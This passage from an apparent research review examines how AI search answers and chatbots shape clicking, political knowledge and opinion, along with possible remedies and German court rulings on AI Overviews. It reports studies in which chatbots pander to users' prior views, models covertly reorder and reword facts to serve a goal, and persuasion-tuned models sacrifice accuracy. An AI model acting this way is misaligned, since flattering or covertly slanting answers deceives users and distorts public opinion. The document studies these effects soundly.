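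People say they click through to sources more often than browsing records suggest. In a survey of 1,000 American adults for a marketing agency, more than eight in ten said they still clicked on a link after reading an AI Overview (Tobitt, 2025, *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview*). The most common answer was "sometimes", at 41.5%, and 13.3% said every time. Someone who clicks after one search in twenty could honestly answer "sometimes", so the survey and the browsing records may conflict less than they seem to.

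### Who stops clicking?

If people open fewer pages because they trust the answer, those with more trust in AI should click less when an Overview is present. The first draft by Agarwal and Sen gives some support for this. Among people who could see Overviews, those who trusted information from AI made about 0.10 fewer clicks per search than the others. When the extension hid the Overviews, the gap was only 0.02, but the change in the gap was not statistically significant. Overviews did reduce clicks significantly more among people who felt comfortable using AI tools, and among people older than 37.

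Clicks clearly fell only when people were searching for information, according to PPC Land's account of the later draft. When people were trying to reach a particular website or buy something, the effects were smaller and could have been due to chance.

The visits that Overviews prevented were probably no more careless than the rest, although Google has argued that Overviews mainly remove visits of little value. The later draft found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the pages they opened, how often they left within ten seconds or how often they went back to the results.

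The drop in clicks came with no gain in satisfaction. After two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google Search at about 4 out of 5 and gave similar ratings for information quality and ease of finding information. More than 95% either had not noticed a change in their search pages or were unsure. A second experiment also found fewer visits to publishers and no better experience for users, according to the title of a paper discussed in *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026).

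The groups also reported about the same trust in AI-generated information at the end, so two weeks of ordinary exposure to cited answers does not seem to raise trust in AI generally. But people can accept a particular answer without changing their general opinion of AI.

AI Mode users clicked even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 for everyone who saw ordinary results and Overviews. This comparison is less reliable because many people in the AI Mode group removed the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed were much less satisfied, perhaps because they had to use AI Mode even when they only wanted to open a familiar website.

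### When is it reasonable not to check?

Opening few sources is not proof of over-trust. Checking takes time, and the effort is often wasted when most answers are right. A simple rule is that checking is worthwhile if

chance of an error × chance that the source reveals it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose 10% of answers contain an error, opening the source would reveal half of those errors, and a check takes one minute. If bad advice about descaling a kettle would waste ten minutes, a check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes. If an error about a medicine could lead to a week in hospital, or about 10,000 minutes, a check saves an average of 500 minutes. Checking the medical answer would still be worthwhile if only one answer in a thousand were wrong.

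The second term matters because opening a source that repeats the answer's mistake will only make the reader more confident. For some questions, a reader would do better to search again or ask a professional, and neither would show up as a click on a citation. So some people who never open a cited page may still be checking the answers that matter to them.

This defence works only if people know roughly how often answers are wrong and can tell which errors would be serious. An answer about a rare drug interaction can look just as confident as one about a kettle. The click data don't show whether people check more when the stakes are high. People in one small study opened more sources when a question went against their views, but those aren't necessarily the questions where an error would be serious.

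Readers also have less incentive to check sources when the subject is politics. A voter who is wrong about ranked-choice voting loses almost nothing personally, because a single vote rarely decides anything, so it can be reasonable for each reader to skip the sources. But if millions of people read answers with the same slant and don't check the sources, the effect on public opinion could be large, even though none of them has been especially careless.

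## Do people end up better or worse informed?

People who research a political question with a chatbot seem to learn about as much as people who use a search engine. This is the strongest evidence against alarm, because it comes from randomised trials that tested belief in true and false statements. But people's opinions can change as they become better informed, and even a small change could matter if millions of people changed in the same way.

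### Chatbots compared with search engines

The largest trials come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

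The researchers then ran trials with 2,858 other people. In the main trial, 1,147 participants used a 7-point scale to rate their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person researched two of these topics with either a search engine or one of three chatbots, then rated the statements again. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among search users. Agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10 points, respectively. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes to finish, and search users took about 20.

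The apparent advantage of chatbots could easily be chance. After allowing for changes on topics people had not researched, Luettgau and colleagues estimated the effect of research at 0.26 on their model's scale. The difference between the tools was 0.02 in favour of chatbots, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, and they argue that the tools are equivalent because the interval covers that whole range. But to show equivalence, the interval would have to fit inside the range. The true difference could be as large as a third of the whole effect in favour of search, or half of it in favour of chatbots.

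In separate trials with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed belief in true and false statements. That is reassuring, but a model that argues for random sides will push some people towards the truth and others away from it, so the average could stay the same even if many people changed their minds.

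The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". The chatbots in its trials could not search the web, so it did not test synthesised answers with citations. Participants also spent far longer on their research than most people spend on an AI Overview.

Other experiments agree with the main result. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety, in which Americans were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and about as much as Google users.

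AI tools may have an advantage when reliable pages are scarce, as they often are just after a story breaks. Kylan Rutherford, a political scientist at New York University, describes a test of this in the Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*. People looked into recent false stories using either Google or Perplexity, an AI tool that retrieves current web pages. Both increased belief in the stories, but Perplexity increased it much less.

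That result may not apply to the summaries on a search page. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared how often different tools exposed users to falsehoods spread by states. Chatbots did better than ordinary search results, but AI summaries did worse. Most people encounter synthesised answers in those summaries, so the good results for chatbots are only partly reassuring.

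### A chatbot limited to an official guide

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot that answered from California's official voter guide, which includes neutral analysis and arguments from both sides. Relying on the guide avoids most of the problems of source selection. In about 11% of exchanges, the chatbot replied that it could not find the requested information.

In October 2024, the researchers gave 1,463 Californians either BallotBot or the digital guide. Each person answered questions about one of three ballot measures: raising the minimum wage, allowing more rent control, or increasing penalties for some drug and theft offences. The answers to basic questions were in the first page or two of the guide's text, while in-depth questions required reading further.

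| Outcome | Voter guide | Difference with BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | −0.9 points (not significant) |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | +13.7 points |
| Quiz a week later, without the guide or BallotBot | 66.2% | −0.3 points (not significant) |
| Said they voted on the assigned measure | 85.0% | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Said they voted yes on the minimum wage | 65.6% | +1.0 points (not significant) |
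| Said they voted yes on rent control | 53.3% | +8.6 points (not significant) |
| Said they voted yes on criminal penalties | 52.7% | +9.0 points (not significant) |

BallotBot also roughly halved overconfidence (high certainty about a wrong answer) on in-depth questions. At the end of the survey, 11.6% of BallotBot users clicked through to information on another measure, compared with 6.8% of people who had the guide.

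But participants could consult their source during the first quiz, and in about a third of exchanges they pasted the quiz question into BallotBot. The 13.7-point improvement therefore shows that BallotBot helped people find answers, but they may never have learned them. When tested from memory a week later, BallotBot users did no better than people who had used the guide. They also gave no better reasons for how they planned to vote.

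The results on voting are much less certain. Ash and colleagues describe them as generally indicating no effect, but only 218 to 262 people reported a vote on each measure. For the measure on criminal penalties, the 95% interval runs from about 3 percentage points fewer yes votes to 21 more, so the experiment can't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close vote.

### Do people learn less deeply?

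People might learn the same facts from an AI answer but understand the subject less well because they have done less of the work. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants and found that people developed shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web search, even when the core facts were the same.

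In one of the experiments, participants wrote advice based on what they had learned. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators who did not know which tool the writers had used rated the advice from AI users as less helpful, informative and trustworthy. They were also less willing to follow it.

A much smaller study found no such difference on public debates. In *Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), 194 people listed arguments about a topic such as vegetarianism or school uniforms before and after using a search engine or a GPT-5 mini chatbot. Search users added an average of 2.58 new arguments and chatbot users 2.77. Search users' explanations of their own views scored 2.85 out of 4 for critical reasoning, and chatbot users' scored 2.82.

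The tasks may explain the conflict. Most people already know the main arguments about school uniforms, so they have less to learn from either tool. Chatbot users also spent about eight minutes on the task, compared with five and a half for search users, so they may have matched the search group only by spending more time.

### How can knowledge rise while opinion tilts?

A knowledge test counts how many facts people know, but their opinions also depend on which facts they know. Suppose someone knows two findings about free buses, that trips rose and that the buses are crowded. They then read the favourable answer and learn about the savings, the quicker journeys and the cost to the city. They now know five of the six findings, three encouraging and two discouraging, where before they knew one of each. They would score higher on a knowledge test and probably think better of the policy, without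 believing anything false.

Something similar happened with the summaries of the Seattle strike and the student protests, where GPT-4o's framing moved readers' opinions. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports how well people remembered the facts. It seems to describe the same experiment as the earlier paper on opinions, since both have the same main researchers, events and sample of 1,912 people.

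People who read GPT-4o's default summaries answered more factual questions correctly than people who read Wikipedia (d = 0.48). Those who read summaries with a liberal or conservative slant also did better, though the slant moved their opinions too. Karell and colleagues suggest that AI text is easier to follow, and these summaries did have shorter sentences than Wikipedia. But the researchers tested recall only immediately after reading, with three questions per event.

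Opinions can also change without a measured change in knowledge. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American students to use ChatGPT to evaluate information about flu vaccination and climate change. Misconceptions about the vaccine fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a 7-point scale, and attitudes to vaccination improved. Misconceptions about climate change stayed at 2.20, but support for climate action rose from 5.58 to 5.81.

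The students may have had few climate misconceptions to correct, or the test may not have measured what they learned. The study had no control group, so some of the changes could have come from answering the same questions twice or from students guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

A change of opinion after learning something isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Someone who learns that a vaccine is safer than they thought has good reason to view it more favourably. In the British trials, doing research moved people towards progressive statements and away from conservative ones whether they used chatbots or search engines, and the estimated difference between the two was again close to zero (0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.16). The facts people found, the slant of the available material, or both could have caused the shift.

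One way to judge such changes is to compare them with how opinions change when people have a good opportunity to think. *DeliberationBench* (2026) makes this comparison using deliberative polls, in which people read balanced material and discuss an issue before giving their opinions. Among 4,088 Americans, conversations with six language models shifted beliefs in much the same way as deliberative polls had. The result might not hold for a one-sided search summary, since the study tested conversations.

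### What could small shifts do at scale?

Suppose opinions on an issue follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on the midpoint between support and opposition. If everyone shifts towards support by d standard deviations, the share of people who cross the midpoint is

Φ(d) − 0.5 ≈ 0.4 × d

Here Φ(d) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point d standard deviations above the average. For shifts of 0.1 and 0.25, the results are

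Φ(0.1) − 0.5 = 0.540 − 0.5 = 0.040

Φ(0.25) − 0.5 = 0.599 − 0.5 = 0.099

A shift of 0.1 moves about 4 people in 100 across the midpoint, and a shift of 0.25 moves about 10. The larger shift is about what one-sided AI summaries produced in the experiment with mock search pages. Fewer people cross when opinion is already lopsided, because fewer are near the midpoint. If 84% already support a policy, a shift of 0.1 moves only 2.3 more people in 100 into support, and a shift of 0.25 moves 5.3.

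These figures hold only if everyone reads an answer with the same slant and the effect lasts. Suppose instead that 30% of voters read a one-sided answer and half of the 0.25 shift remains on election day. The remaining shift of 0.125 would move 5 in 100 of those readers across the midpoint, or 1.5 in 100 of all voters. If 60% of the answers favour one side and 40% the other, most of the shifts would cancel out, leaving a net change of 0.3 in 100 voters.

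California's minimum wage measure lost by about 50.7% to 49.3% in the final count, with more than 15 million votes cast. It would have passed if slightly more than 0.7 voters in 100 had switched from no to yes, so a net change of 1.5 in 100 would have been enough, but one of 0.3 would not. The 1.5 and 0.3 come from invented inputs and don't estimate what AI answers did in California, but the example shows that the direction of the slant can matter as much as its size.

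### What would make the effect smaller or larger?

Shifts in opinion may fade before people vote, which would reduce the effect on elections. People are also harder to persuade on familiar topics, and the issues that dominate elections are usually familiar.

Most people have other sources too. In the British survey, 54% said they had used television to follow politics over the previous four weeks, while 9% named chatbots. Friends and colleagues may also weaken an AI system's influence. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found in a simulation that a neutral model had more influence in groups of like-minded people than in mixed groups.

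Distrust could also limit persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Such distrust protects people from slanted answers but also makes them harder to correct.

Politics is a small part of what people ask AI systems about. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million publicly available conversations, and most of it was practical requests, such as explaining a policy or drafting a letter. However, the conversations are not a representative sample, and an AI system can frame a policy in many ways when explaining it.

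Repetition could make the effect larger, since someone who looks up immigration ten times in a year may see the same emphasis each time.

The effect could also be larger if one system answers everyone. Suppose 100 newspapers with equal readerships each shift their readers' opinions by 0.1 standard deviations in a random direction. The shifts mostly cancel out, so the typical change in average opinion is 0.1 / √100 = 0.01 standard deviations. A single system that shifts everyone by 0.1 in the same direction has ten times the effect on the average. Real newspapers' slants aren't random, and AI Overviews vary from day to day even for the same search, though changes in wording would not remove a slant that comes from the model's training.

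### Do changed opinions lead to changed behaviour?

A person whose survey answer crosses the midpoint may still vote as before. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested the link between attitudes and behaviour in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to sign a real petition with their name and email address, on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations about the petition increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

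Approaches that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight strategies. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

With so few data points, these correlations are very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relation is possible. The comparison between strategies is more convincing. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies.

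The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Information may persuade doubters without getting them to act, while people who already agree may need only a prompt.

AI search answers mostly provide information and rarely ask the reader to do anything, so they may affect attitudes more than behaviour. But the correlations compare strategies, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to act. Voting also differs from signing a petition, because most voters will cast a ballot anyway and a changed opinion may be enough to change their choice. The BallotBot researchers asked people how they had voted, but too few answered to settle the question.

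### Are people's views becoming more alike?

If millions of people consult a few similar systems, their opinions could converge. *DeliberationBench* gives some reason to expect this. Its six models had very similar effects on beliefs, with no significant overall difference between them on any of the 12 topics, although participants liked some models much more than others.

In the *Financial Times* analysis *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch reports that the main chatbots all nudge people away from extreme positions. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, xAI's Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. Burn-Murdoch's analysis used survey responses to simulate users, so it did not measure whether real people became more moderate. A critic in UnHerd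 (2026) called it "at best, questionable".

Another test with simulated users suggests the opposite. In *AI Pandering*, language models played people with different political leanings in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations, and they recommended different news sources to users with different leanings. If chatbots treat real users the same way, they could keep people's views apart. One-sided questions could also do this.

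Experiments with real people have found some convergence of opinion, but in small groups. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people thought through a policy issue before discussing it with others. Discussion brought the most extreme opinions in each group closer together, most of all among people who had prepared with an AI system. Preparing with AI did not change the overall direction in which opinions moved, so opinions can converge without being pushed to one side.

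*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) passed opinions through networks of people, AI systems or both. The all-human network ended with the most diverse opinions, and the mixed one seemed to converge faster. But the researchers ran each of these two only once, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

Over a longer period, models could learn from text that earlier models influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) simulated a loop in which a model learned a group's beliefs and the group's members then consulted it. After 200 rounds, their beliefs had become extremely concentrated. However, the simulated members were instructed to update their views every round, while real people can ignore an answer or read something else.

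## What would help beyond citations?

Citations do little about answers that rely on poor pages, leave out one side or use slanted wording, and few readers follow the links. The table returns to the invented answer that praised free buses and matches each way such an answer could fail with changes that might help.

| Failure | What it would look like | Changes that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | The linked page doesn't mention a 30% rise in trips | Checking statements before display; liability for false ones |
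| Poor source | The figure comes from a campaign group's leaflet | Stricter source selection; showing who published each page |
| One-sided selection | The answer omits the finding on car traffic | Two-sided answers; a second model that argues the opposite case |
| Slanted framing | Trips "jumped" instead of "rose" | Instructions about wording; warnings about slant |
| Over-trust | The reader accepts everything at a glance | Warnings; displays that encourage checking |

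### Filtering claims and sources

The most direct remedy for unsupported claims is for the company to check each statement against its cited pages and delete any that the pages don't support. Auditors already use software for this check, and its error rates suggest how often such a filter would delete supported statements or miss unsupported ones.

If the filter made mistakes as often as the model that checked health answers for Agnoli and colleagues, it would raise the share of supported statements in those answers from about 57% to 92%. It would also delete about a quarter of the supported statements, possibly including warnings or caveats that the reader needed. A more accurate filter would delete fewer supported statements.

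This filter would not catch bad sources, because a statement copied from a bad page would pass it. Allaham's *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), summarised by beSpacific, examined what ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited in response to 712 real queries about politics, health and the environment. About 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated. Such pages may be accurate, so excluding all of them would lose some good material. But citing a page that only repeats what another model wrote adds no independent evidence.

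Source selection could also get worse for reasons outside the model. Google lets publishers opt out of its AI features. If careful publishers opt out more often than careless ones, the answers will draw on a poorer set of pages.

### Four ways of showing sources

Companies can also make sources easier to inspect. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four displays in an experiment with 372 people. Each participant wrote a short essay on universal health care, social media regulation or heritable gene editing, with help from a chatbot that searched the web. They had to exchange at least four messages with it and cite at least four sources.

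| Display | Where the source details appeared | Average number of times a person opened a source | Average total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a box when the pointer was over a citation | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | In a list below the answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | Beside the sentence that cited the source | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

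People opened the most sources when the display showed the least information about them. They probably had to click to find out what a source was, while the hover card gave them the title, website and an extract without a click. Opening more pages therefore may not mean more careful checking. A few keen readers also account for much of the reading time.

The main result concerns critical thinking. GPT-5.1 scored the essays on skills such as combining sources and weighing evidence. Compared with the collapsible list, the sidebar went with lower scores when the chatbot had given few citations and higher scores when it had given many. In the researchers' model, sidebar users start 0.36 points behind and gain 0.02 points with each citation, so they catch up at

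0.36 / 0.02 = 18 citations

Because the published figures are rounded, the point where the sidebar pulls ahead could be anywhere from about 14 to 24 citations. The average participant saw about 26 over the whole conversation, so the sidebar would have been slightly ahead. He and Liu suggest that the sidebar works as an external memory, so people don't have to keep track of many sources in their heads. Hover cards showed a similar pattern for one skill, judging how strong the evidence is.

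The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. He and Liu assigned the displays at random but not the number of citations, which depended on what people asked and how long they kept asking. People who saw many citations may have been more diligent to begin with. The researchers also tested many combinations of display and skill, and some would probably look significant by chance. The essays were only about 125 words, which left little room to show critical thinking.

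Trust in the chatbot didn't differ significantly between the displays. He and Liu conclude that designers can safely add some friction to encourage checking. But sidebar users rated the chatbot as less useful when it gave few citations, which might matter to a company. None of the answers contained planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether any display helps people notice an unsupported claim. An earlier experiment found that marking how certain a statement is can lower trust in disputed claims, but none of He and Liu's displays showed readers which statements to doubt.

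These participants also had to use sources to finish the task. Ordinary searchers rarely open one, and a better display can only help people who look at it.

### Do warnings reduce the effect of slanted AI text?

A warning can reach people who never look at a source. Three sets of experiments tested warnings, with conflicting results. One, in the other paper summarised by beSpacific (*Science Advances*, March 2026), involved AI writing assistants. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short message about how chatbots can mislead. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT leaned towards the political party they opposed.

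| Experiments | What participants did | What the AI did | What the warning told them | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistants (2,582 people) | Wrote about a social issue | Suggested text that favoured one side | The assistant is biased | None detected |
| Orchinik and Rand (3,208 people) | Discussed a political issue with a chatbot | Argued for a change of view | Chatbots may try to persuade and may select their facts | Cut the change in opinion by about half |
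| DiGiuseppe and Robison (2,144 people) | Discussed an economic misconception they held | Argued truthfully for the view of most economists | ChatGPT leans towards the other party | Cut the correction by 28% |

The writing experiments follow an earlier one, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant that favoured one side. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

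The newer experiments covered issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The assistant completed people's sentences as they typed, which moved their attitudes more than reading similar suggestions as ordinary text did. Most participants did not notice the bias. The researchers warned some people before they wrote and others afterwards, but Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

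*Reactive Writers* (2026), another study of people using a slanted assistant, offers a possible explanation for why the warnings failed. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already filtered the ideas they could consider. Someone on guard against bias can reject a bad suggestion but won't think of every good one the assistant left out. Participants also reworked the assistant's suggestions into their own voice, which may have made its framing feel like their own. The study doesn't establish cause and effect.

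Orchinik and Rand's participants faced a more obvious attempt at persuasion. In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The models argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started near the middle of the scale. The warning explained that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, may emphasise one side of an issue, and can be instructed to persuade or manipulate.

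Pooling the two studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (95% interval, 36.8% to 59.5%). Measured in points, the average reduction was closer to a quarter. Warnings removed 2.06 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an average change of 8.42 points among people who saw no warning. The averages weight the two studies and the various issues differently, so neither fraction is exact. The reduction was clear in the first study (1.81 points) but only borderline statistically significant in the second (3.23 points).

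Some participants in the second study also learned which side the model would argue for. This detail made no detectable difference, so a general message may work as well as a specific one. That would be useful, because the company or campaign behind a slanted chatbot is unlikely to disclose its aims.

Part of the effect could come from what people thought the researchers wanted. Anyone who has just read that chatbots manipulate people may be reluctant to report a change of mind. This is less of a concern in the first study, where the outcome included a choice between two charities for a $100 donation, but the second relied on survey answers alone.

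The wording of a warning also seems to matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave one group a mild caution that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools. The two partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more. Orchinik and Rand's message was also general, but it mentioned manipulation and hidden motives. A bland notice that AI can make mistakes may therefore be less effective than a message about persuasion, though nobody compared the two in the same experiment.

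Like a chatbot's argument, a search answer is visibly someone else's text, which a reader can question. But like a writing assistant's suggestions, it doesn't look like an attempt to persuade, and the reader can't see which findings it omitted. None of the three sets of experiments tested a search answer, so half is probably too optimistic an estimate for a warning on a results page.

### Do warnings weaken good answers too?

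In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warning made people less likely to accept a correction. Participants held beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers told ChatGPT to be as persuasive as possible without deceiving or inventing evidence.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 with the strongest warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party. Among people who had held the misconception firmly, 34.4% abandoned it without a warning, compared with 22.1% with the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning stayed engaged, and they wrote and argued more.

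The warning also slightly lowered people's trust in AI (d = −0.10) and their willingness to use it again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20). Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust. They estimated a drop of 0.83 points out of 100, and their data are consistent with a drop of up to 2.35. They infer that the message protects people specifically against political persuasion. But people can trust AI as much as before and still discount what it tells them next, even an honest correction. The studies don't show whether warned people would do this, because the chatbots were always trying to change people's minds.

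Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how often answers mislead. Suppose someone reads 100 answers. The 80 fair ones each move the reader one point towards the truth, and the 20 slanted ones each move the reader one point away from it.

| Warning | Effect of fair answers | Effect of slanted answers | Net movement towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +80 | −20 | +60 |
| Halves the effect of every answer | +40 | −10 | +30 |
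| Halves the effect of slanted answers only | +80 | −10 | +70 |

The indiscriminate warning leaves this reader worse off. If the proportions were reversed, as they might be with a chatbot run by a political campaign, the same warning would halve the reader's movement away from the truth, from 60 points to 30. A strong warning therefore makes more sense for systems known to be designed to persuade than for a search engine whose answers are mostly sound. To find a warning that works selectively, researchers would have to show the same people both honest and slanted answers.

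### Two-sided answers and debate

Companies could instead change the answer itself, which would also help readers who ignore warnings. The simplest change is to instruct the model to give the main points on each side. In a chatbot experiment, Leung and Urminsky (2025) showed that a hidden instruction of this kind can change what people believe without making the answers seem less useful. The chatbot in He and Liu's experiment had a similar instruction, but every participant used that chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the instruction had.

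Including both sides doesn't guarantee fair framing. In the *JANUS* study (2026), models with a goal kept almost all the facts on both sides but changed the order and wording to suit that goal. A rule that each answer must mention opposing evidence would catch an answer that left out the car traffic finding, but not one that put it last, after three enthusiastic paragraphs.

A stricter rule could give each side equal space, but this risks false balance. The gardening blog's mistaken claim that vinegar kills dandelions for good would then look like one side of an unsettled question.

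Showing the disagreement is one way to reduce this risk. The answer could report that three universities found that the root grows back, while a blog claims it dies. The reader can then judge how much weight to give each side. Several pages may have copied the same report, so describing the evidence behind each claim is better than counting sources. This works only if the system retrieves the dissenting pages, which it may not do if the question was one-sided.

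In a debate between models, one model answers the question and a second argues against the answer, using the same pages or searching for others. If the first model leaves out the car traffic, mentioning it would strengthen the second model's argument. Debate could show readers omissions that they can't detect by opening the cited pages, without requiring them to do the research themselves. The debate could also take place before the answer appears, with the second model listing omissions and the first revising its draft.

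However, a debater can win an argument without informing anyone. In the political persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), the settings that persuaded people most tended to produce less accurate claims, and competing debaters would have the same incentive to sacrifice accuracy. Requiring truthful arguments would help only partly, since a model under that rule still increased belief in conspiracy theories in the experiment by Costello and colleagues (2026).

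Two skilled debaters can also make a settled question look open. If they are copies of one model, they may share its slant and overlook the same evidence. Someone still has to judge which objections are serious, and most readers of a search page are unlikely to read a debate.

### Who is responsible for a false answer?

Legal liability gives AI companies a reason to fix answers that readers don't check. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026).

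In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a publisher's online shop. The resulting Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company, which did not mention the publisher. The publisher complained on 2 February, but a similar text appeared eight days later. Later versions included a warning not to confuse the two businesses.

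*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that under German law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages is liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. But the Munich court decided that an Overview is Google's own statement, because it has its own wording and structure and, in this case, made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court also reasoned that the web would be hard to use without search engines, but not without Overviews.

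Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that whoever makes a statement remains responsible for it, even if readers have the chance to disprove it. It compared readers of Overviews to people who read only the headlines on a front page, whom German courts already protect when a headline is misleading by itself. It added that an Overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

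The ruling is most useful against unsupported false claims that damage an identifiable person or company. It also covers some poorly sourced claims. Google pointed to negative reviews of the publisher on rating websites, but the court rejected this defence because unverified comments by unknown customers did not show that the accusations were true.

Lawsuits like this one can do little about slant. Under the rules the court applied, people must usually tolerate true statements, even damaging ones. The publisher also asked the court to ban the claim that it sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court refused because neither Overview contained that claim, and readers could at most have inferred it. An impression that arises "between the lines" is unlawful only if it is a factual claim that readers cannot avoid inferring. An answer that leaves out the drawbacks of free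 buses defames nobody, so nobody could sue for defamation over it.

Other courts may not follow the Munich ruling. Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reports that Google announced an appeal and that the ruling was not yet final in June. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that on 1 June a regional court in Berlin declined to treat AI summaries as Google's own commercial statements. It held that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites.

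Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging on liability, citing decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, but leaves out the Berlin ruling. The Berlin and Munich rulings may conflict less than they appear to, since the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and the Munich case a company's reputation. An appeal in the Hamm case could let Germany's highest civil court clarify the question of liability.

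European Union law played a minor part in the Munich case. The court found that the AI Act would only have let the publisher complain to a regulator, in addition to its rights under German law. It also refused Google the protection that the Digital Services Act gives to companies that host other people's content. Grünecker thinks a new EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which is not binding and relies on transparency and risk management, fits the Berlin decision better. The firm warns that liability for every generated sentence could make companies remove too much.

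### A legal duty to tell the truth

A broader duty could cover errors that harm no one in particular. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue that subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers in a confident tone are a greater danger than obvious inventions. They call this "careless speech". Each instance may do little damage, but together they could distort public knowledge over time and make it more uniform. They found that existing EU law contains few duties to tell the truth, and that those mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or public bodies.

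They propose that companies offering general-purpose models should have a legal duty to reduce careless speech. They start from an earlier German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The Munich court also discussed autocomplete and concluded that an Overview goes further, because it offers an answer rather than just a way to complete the question.

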